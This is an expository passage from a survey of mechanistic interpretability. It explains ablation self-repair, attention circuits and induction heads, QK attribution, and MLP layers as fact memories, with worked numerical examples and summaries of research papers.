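McGrath and colleagues expected ablating a component to change the output at least as much as the component's direct contribution did, since ablation could also damage later computation. They tested this on Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model, with 1,209 CounterFact prompts that the model could answer. At the final token, they measured each layer's direct effect on the score of the model's preferred answer. They then replaced the layer's output with outputs from 15 other prompts and measured the total effect. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect.

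To find out why, they measured every later layer's direct contribution again after each ablation. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more. They call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The late MLP layers, which had been lowering the preferred answer's score, now lowered it less. When the ablated layer was near the middle of the model, the two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training. Dropout therefore can't be the full explanation for such backups, although some researchers had suspected it was their source.

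The two reactions can produce identical numbers but have different implications. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP layer responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head removes both terms, so the total effect is −0.3. No other component has compensated for the loss, because the head's net contribution was only 0.3. Now suppose that the head adds 1 and that, after its removal, a previously idle head adds 0.7. The total effect is again −0.3, but in normal use the first head supplied the whole 1. To tell the cases apart, we need to know what the later component was doing before the ablation.

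Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the phenomenon in single heads and on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head's direct effect falls by 0.5 but the right answer's logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many late-layer heads across several model families, on the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, removing a helpful head even raised the right answer's logit. We therefore can't use the 70% from Chinchilla to correct the results of other ablations.

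Some of this repair needs no backup component. In the worked example, removing head A shrinks the normalisation divisor, so the logit of "basketball" falls by 2.7 instead of the expected 4.3, even if no later component reacts. The logit of "football" rises for the same reason, so the lead does not recover. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. A small number of neurons also account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most active repairing neuron in the final layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. These neurons had often been opposing the answer before the head was removed, as in the case where no component takes over.

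*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that the mechanism of repair changes with scale. It separates repair into normalisation, backup heads, and heads that stop suppressing a name once earlier heads promote it less, and compares four sizes of the OPT model after the same initial loss of 0.5 logits. The suppressing heads offset less of the loss as models grew, and in the 6.7-billion-parameter model their response made the loss slightly worse. That model still showed substantial repair overall, so the other mechanisms must have supplied it.

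Similar reactions occur without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to add a vector that points partly opposite to the previous layer's output. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the output often made the next layer write in its direction instead. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so conclusions about how its layers interact may not hold for newer models.

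Hochman and colleagues found redundancy in factual recall itself. For about 80% of 2,000 facts in Llama 3.1 8B, and 83% in Qwen3 8B, a different set of layers could also build up the information the model needed to answer. They do not know whether the models use these alternatives in undisturbed runs. But because the alternatives exist, a model might still answer "basketball" when we bypass a layer, even if it used that layer to produce the answer in the original run.

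Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is often tolerable in a search for important components, because a few components matter far more than the rest and a head whose effect shrinks by 70% may still stand out. The risk of missing a component is greatest when its importance is borderline or repair is nearly complete. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes one remedy, in which Gong and colleagues ablate the main components first and then measure which others have become more important.

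### States the model never meets

Models aren't trained with heads missing, so how a model behaves under ablation may show little about how it normally works. Zero ablation is especially risky because zero may be far from the component's usual outputs. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. Zero ablation reduced the normalisation divisor on all of these tokens, while resample ablation reduced it on 91%. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, freezing the normalisation, or patching single paths.

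Values from real prompts can also combine into an unnatural state. Suppose a model's natural states all lie within a circle of radius 1, and two of them are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Patching the second number of the second state into the first gives (0.9, 0.9), which lies outside the circle because its length is about 1.27. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, in a simple geometric case like this, patching enough pairs is certain to produce unnatural states. It also shows that common interventions produce them in practice.

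An unnatural state doesn't always invalidate a result, because the unusual part may not affect the output. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, tries to identify when it matters. It measures how far a patched activation lies from the component's average, relative to its normal spread, and flags distances above 2. It labels a flagged patch as possibly spurious if the patch also has at least a tenth of the effect under study. The threshold looks too strict for long vectors. If a component's outputs had 1,600 numbers and followed the bell-shaped distribution that the library fits, even a typical natural output would lie at a distance of about 40. Checking one component at a time also can't detect an impossible combination of individually normal states, such as Ruth's state at the name alongside states computed from Jordan elsewhere.

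## Attention: where a head looks and what it copies

Patching may show that "basketball" depends on a head at "of", but not why the head attends to "Jordan" instead of "plays", or what it copies from "Jordan". Four matrices learned in training, Q, K, V and O, determine both.

Let xᵢ be the normalised state at position i. From the state at the position it writes to, the head computes a query, qᵢ = Qxᵢ. From the state at each position j that it can draw on, it computes a key, kⱼ = Kxⱼ, and a value, vⱼ = Vxⱼ. Three steps follow:

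score(i, j) = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d

A(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / sum of exp(score(i, m)) over all positions m up to i

output(i) = O × (sum of A(i, j)vⱼ over all positions j up to i)

Here d is the number of entries in a query or key, which is 64 in GPT-2 XL. A softmax produces the weights A(i, j), which form the attention pattern.

Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrices together in pairs:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)xⱼ/√d

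output(i) = sum of A(i, j)(OV)xⱼ

The expression xᵀMy multiplies y by the matrix M and takes the dot product of the result with x, which gives a single number. The QK circuit uses the product QᵀK, and the OV circuit uses OV. In GPT-2 XL both products are 1,600 by 1,600 matrices, but each reduces its input to 64 numbers before producing its output, so a head compares and copies only a small part of each state.

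### A three-token example

In an invented example, a head with d = 1 writes to "plays" in the tokens "Michael Jordan plays". Each state has three numbers. The first is high at the end of a person's name, the second is high if basketball is relevant, and the third is high where the model needs a fact about a person. The head's query is the third number, its key is the first, and its value is the second. O adds the result back to the second number. The query at "plays" is 1.

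| Position | State | Key | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.114 | 0 | 0 |
| Jordan | (3, 2, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0.844 | 2 | 1.69 |
| plays | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | 0 | 0 |

The state at "plays" becomes (0, 1.69, 1). The head attends to "Jordan" because of one number there and copies a different number. If we raised the 2 at "Jordan" to 5, the head would copy more but its attention pattern would stay the same. If we raised the score of "Michael" from 1 to 3, the weight on "Jordan" would fall from 0.84 to 0.49, even though nothing at "Jordan" had changed.

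Normalisation aside, the attention pattern is the only nonlinear part of a head. If we freeze the pattern at its values from one run, the head's output is a linear function of the states. This makes the output much easier to trace but leaves the pattern itself unexplained.

The separation of the two circuits also restricts what a head can do. If a single head raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". The head attends to "keep" from both prepositions, and what it copies can't depend on which preposition it attends from. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the weights of one-layer models without MLP layers.

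Most heads in those small models copied tokens. To count them, Elhage and colleagues multiplied each head's OV matrix by the embedding and unembedding to get how attending to each token changes every token's logit, then examined the eigenvalues of the product. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to some combination of tokens raises the logits of the same combination. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying heads. The measure isn't conclusive. With two tokens, the matrix with rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1.

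### How two heads form an induction head

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", the head raises "Sally". It can't do this alone, because the embedding of "Sally" contains no trace of the word before it, so the second "Aunt" has nothing there to match. In the simplest version, an earlier head supplies the missing information:

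1. A previous-token head attends from "Sally" to the first "Aunt", and adds a vector to the state at "Sally" that records "Aunt" as the previous token.
2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "Aunt" matches this vector in the key at "Sally".
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "Sally" to the second "Aunt", where it raises the logit of "Sally".

Let e(t) be the embedding of token t, and P the OV matrix of the previous-token head. The induction head's score then includes the term

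e(tᵢ)ᵀ(QᵀK)P e(tⱼ₋₁)/√d,

which is large when the current token is the same as the token before position j. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because one head's output enters another's keys. In Q-composition it enters the queries, and in V-composition the values. Only K- and Q-composition change where the later head attends.

To test the account, Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model sequences of random tokens, repeated three times. Statistics about which words usually follow one another don't help with such sequences, but the induction heads still found the right positions. Where a token had no earlier match, they attended to the first token of the text and did nothing. According to a later correction to the paper, a software bug had hidden some of the composition, and two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

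Heads in larger models match more than identical tokens. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, on a text that rhymes "gleam" with "dream". From the end of "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream". Its query side responds to an "ee" sound at the end of a line, and its key side responds to a line break after such a sound. The OV circuit copies the line break, as in literal induction, so only the QK circuit's matching is fuzzy. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy tokens from heads that copy concepts, which handle tasks such as translating a word. When the researchers ablated the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated verbatim.

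### Do attention weights explain an output?

Attention weights are easy to display as a heat map over a text, but the highlighted words do not necessarily cause the output. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether they do in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly using BiLSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, so the state at each word can reflect every other word. An attention layer then averages the states, and a final layer classifies the result.

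Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain the output, they should agree with other measures of importance. They ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes with each word. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation). For film reviews, τ averaged 0.37, but it was about 0.65 with a simpler network that processed each word separately before averaging. For newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, τ was about 0.1 with the first network and 0.65 with the simpler one.

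They also expected different weights to produce different outputs. For each text, they searched for the weights most unlike the original ones that changed the output by no more than 0.01. On one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 with both. Many texts had such alternatives. Changing the weights did change the output for medical records that the network classified as showing diabetes, probably because a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis.

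Alternative weights are easy to find. For example, if every state in a text contributes −4 to the classifier's score, any weights that sum to one also give −4. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, noted that the average film review had 179 tokens, and so 179 weights, but the output was a single number. They also objected that no model had produced the alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace chose them separately for each text, bypassing the parameters that normally compute attention. They argued that the weights the model used can still be *an* explanation, even if other weights would give the same answer.

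Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether attention was useful. Fixing all the attention weights to be equal lowered the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. They remarked that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two news datasets.

They then gave the weights to a simpler classifier that saw each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, it scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the BiLSTM's. They also trained a complete model to give much the same outputs as the BiLSTM with different attention, and the classifier scored only 0.503 with that model's weights. On a similar task about anaemia, though, the weights from a model trained this way did as well as the BiLSTM's (0.932 and 0.931). So the learned weights usually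 contain information about which words matter for a task. Jain and Wallace had asked whether the BiLSTM's own output depended on its weights, and these results do not prove that it did.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants to know which input words mattered should use saliency methods, which are designed for that purpose. Mechanistic interpretability uses attention weights more narrowly, to describe what a head moves between positions. A head moves exactly the vector A(i, j)(OV)xⱼ from position j to position i, so the weight A(i, j) is a real quantity in the computation. But the weight applies to a position rather than a word, so when an induction head attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", its attention pattern doesn't show that the first "Aunt" determined the match.

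The word a head attends to doesn't always show what information the head uses. Luger and colleagues found an example in a text about a trip to Zambia. When a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", it put a weight of 0.87 on the word "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written features for Zambia at "a". The later head seems to respond to places that don't belong together. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

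### A large weight on an empty value

A head may also put most of its weight on a position from which it copies almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads sometimes attend to certain tokens by default when there is no match, and that these tokens have small value vectors. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.1 on "Jordan", whose value vector has length 5. The first token then contributes a vector of length 0.09 and "Jordan" one of length 0.5, even though a heat map of the weights would highlight the first token.

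Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the length of the value vector. Length is still only a rough guide, because a long vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect the answer. For the choice between "basketball" and "football", we can split the head's direct contribution by source position:

contribution from j = A(i, j) × (OV)xⱼ·(u(basketball) − u(football))/s.

The attention weight on the first token matters even if that token contributes little or nothing to the head's output. If we prevented the head from attending there, all the weight would go to "Jordan", and the output would grow from roughly 0.5 to 5. Attending to the first token therefore keeps the head nearly inactive. An analysis of contributions and an attention knockout would give different results for this token, and both would be correct.

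### Splitting the score into pairs of features

Knowing what a head moved does not explain why it attended where it did. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with QK attribution, which splits an attention score into interactions between features. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already traced which features form a head's attention, but Kamath and colleagues developed the idea much further.

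They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer, so that each state is a sum of features, a constant vector and a reconstruction error. If feature m has activation aₘ and direction rₘ, then

score(i, j) = sum of aₘaₙ(rₘᵀQᵀKrₙ)/√d + terms with the constant or the error,

where m runs over the features at the query position i, and n over those at the key position j. The terms add up exactly to the score (in models with the standard form of attention). Fifty active features on each side would give 2,500 pairs, so researchers sort the pairs by size and read the top of the list.

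Suppose a head at the second "Aunt" gives "Sally" a score of 5. Of that score, 3 comes from a query feature for "Aunt" paired with a key feature for "name of an aunt or uncle", and 2 comes from everything else. If the exponentials of the other positions' scores add up to 20, the weight on "Sally" is 0.88. Removing the key feature lowers the score to 2 and the weight to 0.27. Researchers can test this prediction by steering, which means scaling a feature up or down during a run.

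They also need to know which heads to examine. Kamath and colleagues use attribution graphs, which show how features influence each other and the output on one prompt. Earlier graphs froze the attention patterns and added all the heads together. For each link between features in adjacent layers, the new method calculates the share that each head carried, called its head loading:

loading of head h = aₛaₜ × A_h(i, j) × (rₜᵀO_hV_hrₛ),

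where s is the source feature at position j and t the target feature at position i. The product of the first two factors reflects how active the features are, the third how much the head attends, and the last how well its OV circuit turns the source direction into the target direction.

The method works one layer at a time because the number of possible routes grows quickly with depth. With 25 heads per layer, there are 625 chains of two heads through two layers, and 15,625 chains of three heads through three. Placing features at every layer avoids these chains, but the graph's links through MLP layers are then no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt being studied.

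### Aunt Sally, *petit* and 1945

Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it continued with "Sally". An earlier attribution graph had shown a strong link from "Sally" to the answer, but this showed only that the model had copied the name. Using head loadings, they found a small set of heads that carried the link. These heads' attention scores came from two heuristics, attending to any name and attending to the name of an aunt or uncle.

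The previous-token step was also less mechanical than in the textbook account. The heads that carried "Aunt" to "Sally" matched first names on the query side with titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." on the key side. In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", the final heads combined two matches, one between "Mary" and "token after Mary" and one between aunt-or-uncle features on both sides.

To test the account, Kamath and colleagues reduced the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally", but only where they entered the keys of heads with high loadings. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This required steering roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, steering fewer than half as many was enough, which fits their suspicion that later heads started to attend when earlier ones stopped (self-repair). The experiment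 is good evidence that these features guide the heads as a group, but much weaker evidence about any single head.

In the second case, the model completed the prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is") with *grand* ("big"). The researchers had suspected that some heads turn a meaning into its opposite, but could not explain what activated them. QK attribution pointed to "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. Suppressing the "opposite" features made *grand* much less likely, and the model began to predict *petit* or near-synonyms such as *faible* ("weak"). Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

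*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) studied a similar antonym task in a model further trained to make its attention sparse. Five late-layer links carried 80% of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small". Features for "opposite" acted on the key side, so this model may divide the computation differently from the one Kamath and colleagues studied, although the paper describes its results as consistent with theirs.

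The multiple-choice prompt asked when World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered "B". The heads that carried this letter to the answer responded to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. Part of the attention score came from the constant on the query side, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. Features indicating that the model was about to answer a multiple-choice question strengthened this tendency. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the feature on option B and injected it into A or C, and the effects on the model's answer supported their account. They could not fully trace how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because the error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

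Their clearest demonstration of head loadings used questions about a banana's colour. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The features that determine the answer received input from generic noun features and "banana" features at "banana", with no obvious difference between the two cases. The heads did differ, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour matches and another when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of both sets changed "Yes" to "No". Even amplifying the output of one such head could change the answer, so not every task requires steering 3 to 10% of the heads. The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, apparently without first calculating the sum.

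### Competition, position and shared work

QK attribution explains a position's score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Suppose a head scores A at 5, B at 3 and a resting token at 0. The weight on B is 0.12, and it rises to 0.95 if A is absent. The head in effect attends to A when A is present and otherwise to B, but an analysis of B's score alone would be identical in both cases. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the competitors that matter. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) partly addresses the problem by classifying features as query or key specialists after the softmax, when competition has already taken effect. Luger and colleagues still list as an open question how often heads use competition to set priorities.

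Features found in the residual stream also cannot account for the effect of position on attention in many models. These models rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the score depends on the distance between tokens, which does not appear in the residual stream. If a story has two aunts, for example, the induction head should probably attend to the more recent one, but the analysis of Aunt Sally does not cover this case. Different heads may also attend to different aunts, since Saanum (2025) found that when there are several earlier matches, some induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B attend more to the last and others to the first.

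A single head may also do several unrelated jobs. Luger and colleagues describe an early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, links the pieces of long words, and helps to measure the width of a line. When they tested each year from 1000 to 1999, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Examples had suggested that it covered the whole range, since the tokenizer splits all of these years in the same way.

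None of the texts that most activated the multiple-choice head contained multiple-choice questions. The head also handled sentiment labels and dialogue, and generally seemed to find content that the model had marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues think this is probably one broad job, but can't yet define it precisely enough to test. Calling it a "correct-answer head" would be fair for the World War II prompt but misleading elsewhere.

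Conversely, several heads may perform one function together. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained a sparse network to imitate attention layers in an 18-layer model. Each feature could move information using a mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the network usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features became harder to interpret. In another experiment, one dictionary covering two layers needed about half as many active features as two single-layer dictionaries.

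Jermyn and colleagues took this as significant evidence that models spread the work of attention across heads and layers. But the restricted network was also less flexible, so it might have performed somewhat worse even if a single head handled each job. A year later, Luger and colleagues still had no confirmed example from a real language model of a job that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when several heads are viewed together.

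### Learning features for queries and keys

QK attribution uses features from dictionaries trained to reconstruct the residual stream, which may not be the best units for explaining attention. Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn better units directly by pairing each query feature with one key feature and training the pairs to reproduce a head's attention pattern. When each feature in a pair was a single direction, they could not reproduce the patterns accurately with few active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many others they added. Some of these were interpretable and surprisingly specific, such as one for repeated surnames.

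Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property that the researcher chooses. They collect keys that match a query in that property and keys that do not, average the products qkᵀ in each group, and subtract one average from the other:

ΔC = average of qkᵀ over matches − average of qkᵀ over mismatches.

What the two groups share cancels out. A standard matrix decomposition of ΔC then gives the directions in queries and keys that encode the property. In a small artificial model, swapping the keys' coordinates along these directions moved all the attention from one token to another. The method recovered the right number of dimensions only when the head had enough dimensions to represent all its properties without superposition.

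In Llama 3.1 8B, Lee and colleagues examined heads that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, including fruits and animals, needed only one direction in the query space and one in the key space. Swapping the coordinates along these directions moved some, but not all, of the attention from a fruit to an animal, for example, so the heads must also use something else. For questions about which box holds the jam, heads used both the order of the items (two or three dimensions) and their identity (nine or ten). Changing both moved most of the attention. The method also shows how much of each attention score the chosen properties leave unexplained, but it can't discover a property that nobody thought to test.

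*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) takes the directions from the weights, so it needs no such choice. Any matrix QᵀK splits into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key, that interact only with each other. In Pythia models, a few pairs accounted for most of a head's preference for one token over others. This concentration appeared only after training, and it disappeared when the researchers rotated the directions at random. A short list of directions is easier to inspect than thousands of feature pairs, but each direction still has to be interpreted.

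Others replace the attention layer with a sparse imitation. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, offers attribution graphs of Qwen3-1.7B that include both learned attention units and transcoder features. For each unit, it lists the query and key features that contributed most to its attention. *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (2026) instead builds sparsity into the model. Each query and key keeps only its largest entries, and only entries kept in both affect the score. This method is designed to save computation, and its entries are not guaranteed to correspond to concepts.

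Luger and colleagues doubt that single pairs of directions will be enough for every head. The multiple-choice head may do one job that needs many dimensions at once. Splitting it into pairs would then produce a long list of fragments without describing the job.

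## The MLP layer as a memory for facts

Most researchers have looked in the MLP layers for the weights that link Jordan to basketball. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described each neuron in these layers as one entry in a memory, which compares the state x with a key k (its input weights) and retrieves a value v (its output weights). For a layer with n neurons,

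output = σ(k₁·x + b₁)v₁ + σ(k₂·x + b₂)v₂ + … + σ(kₙ·x + bₙ)vₙ,

where each bias b is a learned number that sets how good the match must be before the neuron becomes active. In a conventional neural memory, a softmax makes the entries compete, as positions do in attention. An MLP layer has no softmax, so hundreds of neurons can be strongly active together.

Suppose a layer has to store three facts: Michael Jordan plays basketball, Michael Phelps swims, and Babe Ruth played baseball. An attention head has already copied the first name to the position of the surname. The state there, x, has one number each for Michael, Babe, Jordan, Phelps and Ruth, which is 1 if the name is present and 0 if not. For "Michael Jordan", x is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0). Every bias is −1, and σ turns negative numbers into zero.

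| Key | Value | k·x | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | basketball | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) | swimming | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0, 1) | baseball | 0 | 0 |

For "Michael Jordan", the layer adds only "basketball". For "Michael Ruth", every k·x is at most 1, so the layer adds nothing. Without the biases, "Michael Jordan" would also retrieve "swimming" at half strength, because Jordan and Phelps share a first name.

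The formula describes any MLP layer, so it can't by itself show that the layer stores facts. Beckmann points out two ways to read the same matrix multiplication. Either each output combines many inputs, as when a network detects a circle from edges, or each input retrieves a stored row of weights. To distinguish them, Beckmann suggests dividing the largest absolute weight leading into an output feature by the sum of all the absolute weights leading into it. Weights of 8, 1 and 1 give 0.8, which suggests retrieval, while 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4, which suggests combination. It is an open question whether trained models fall neatly into two groups by this measure.

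### What activates a neuron

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 10 neurons per layer and found the 25 passages that activated each one most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of a neuron's passages. They found at least one for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. The patterns covered 65% to 80% of the passages.

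In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were repeated words. One neuron in layer 5 responded to passages ending in "press", whether a player had to press a button or someone told the press. Topics were more common in layers 10 to 16, where one neuron responded to television shows. But 25 passages are a tiny sample of a training text with over 100 million tokens, so the patterns describe only what activates a neuron most strongly. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) rates neurons and dictionary features as nearly equal in interpretability.

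The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues decoded each one with the unembedding and compared its top token with the word that came next in the passage that most activated the neuron. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In later layers, they matched for up to 3.5% of neurons, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. The early layers may use directions that the unembedding can't decode, a weakness that also affects the logit lens.

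If these layers are memories, they also usually combine several entries instead of looking up just one. A typical passage activated 10% to 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from every individual neuron's top token. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was usually a common word such as "the" or "of".

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made a stronger claim, that a handful of neurons express each fact. They studied BERT, a 12-layer model that reads text in both directions and fills in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". If a neuron's activation is a, and P(z) is the probability of the right answer when the activation is set to z, the neuron's score is

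score = a × (average slope of P between 0 and a).

They approximated the average with 20 steps. For each prompt, they kept neurons with at least a fifth of the highest score. They then discarded neurons that did not recur across differently worded prompts for the same fact, since those might respond to the wording rather than the fact.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" found 4.13 neurons per fact on average. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of them on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% of its value on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The neurons were much more active on web texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer (with the answer masked) than on texts that mentioned only the subject.

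Two of these results are weaker than they look. Dai and colleagues adjusted the recurrence threshold until the average number of neurons was between two and five, so the small number partly reflects their choice of threshold. Also, a times the average slope equals P(a) − P(0), which is the probability lost when we zero-ablate that neuron. They therefore selected neurons by the effect of ablating them, then found that ablating them had an effect. The comparison group was the most active neurons, which they had not selected this way. The results on web texts are more independent.

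Dai and colleagues also examined neurons only at the blank, where the model produces its answer. Their search would have missed a neuron that added "Dublin" at the position of "Ireland". The neurons they found, mostly in the top layers, may therefore make a prediction from information that other parts of the model retrieved.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. English requires "those horses" and not "that horses", and they traced this rule in BERT to two neurons, one for singular words and one for plural. They found the plural neuron for every pair of words with "these" or "those". By the measures Dai and colleagues had used, these neurons were as localised as those for facts and lay in the same layers.

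Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words such as "these", "both" and "several" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that usually precedes a plural noun but doesn't have to, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a grammatical rule. Suppressing the neurons rarely changed the model's choice between the grammatical and ungrammatical word, reversing it in at most 5.2% of cases. Niu and colleagues argue that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge, partly because edits to these layers often fail to carry over to synonyms.

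Their experiments show that the search doesn't pick out a special kind of neuron for facts. They are less conclusive about whether MLP weights store facts at all. We would also expect weak effects from two to five neurons if a layer spread each fact over hundreds of neurons. A model that learned from text alone could well have learned that Dublin is the capital of Ireland from which words occur together.

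### Looking for the athletes' sports

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how Pythia 2.8B looks up an athlete's sport. They chose athletes' names because the model usually has to combine several tokens before it can find the sport.

They began by removing everything the lookup didn't need. Each prompt included a golfer as an example, but the sport was almost as easy to read from the state when the model saw only the athlete's name. They could also replace the outputs of all attention heads from layer 2 onwards with averages. With both simplifications, the right sport could still be read from the state at the end of the name for 85% of athletes after layer 6, and for up to 94% after later layers. So attention in layers 0 and 1 combines the parts of the name, and the MLP layers from 2 onwards look up the sport.

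For names of two tokens, the team could replace layers 0 and 1 with a sum of two vectors, one for the first name and one for the surname. The remaining network had five MLP layers (2 to 6) with about 10,000 neurons each, and it gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

A linear network couldn't perform this lookup reliably. If f is linear, then

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan),

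so two basketball players would lend their sport to two strangers with the same names. The network has to respond to "Michael" and "Jordan" together, as the neurons in the three-fact memory do.

The simplest explanation was that each neuron does this for several athletes. A neuron that adds up Michael, Tim, Jordan and Duncan and subtracts 1 responds to both players, but also to Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. If each athlete activates many such neurons, and each neuron serves a different group of athletes, the correct facts add up and the errors mostly cancel. This would store more athletes than there are neurons. It also made three predictions, which the Google DeepMind team tested:

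- The five layers should work independently, since every neuron reads the name directly. But performance fell significantly when the team cut the connections between layers, especially those from layer 2.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about an athlete. The team ablated single neurons and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The effects were almost uncorrelated, except for the years of his NBA draft and an Olympics.
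- The neurons that write the sport should themselves combine the two names. To test this, the team compared activations on Michael Jordan, other Jordans, other Michaels and names with neither word.

For the third test, they calculated

excess = a(Michael Jordan) − a(other Jordans) − a(other Michaels) + a(neither),

where a is the average activation. A neuron that responds only to the full name scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and one that merely adds up the two words scores 0. The neurons' own activation functions produced a median of only 23% of the excess that reached the head in layer 16. Most of it must have come from earlier neurons that had already combined the names. The team considered this experiment sound but didn't want to rely on it heavily, because it involved many subjective choices. They also noted that self-repair could have distorted the ablations of single neurons. Together, though,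 the three results make the simple explanation very unlikely.

In the other explanation, the first layers would turn every name into a nearly random code, so that Michael Jordan and Michael Phelps were no longer similar. This is called hashing, a standard technique in computing. Later layers would then look up the code. After hashing, one neuron could respond to all baseball players without also responding to other people who share parts of their names.

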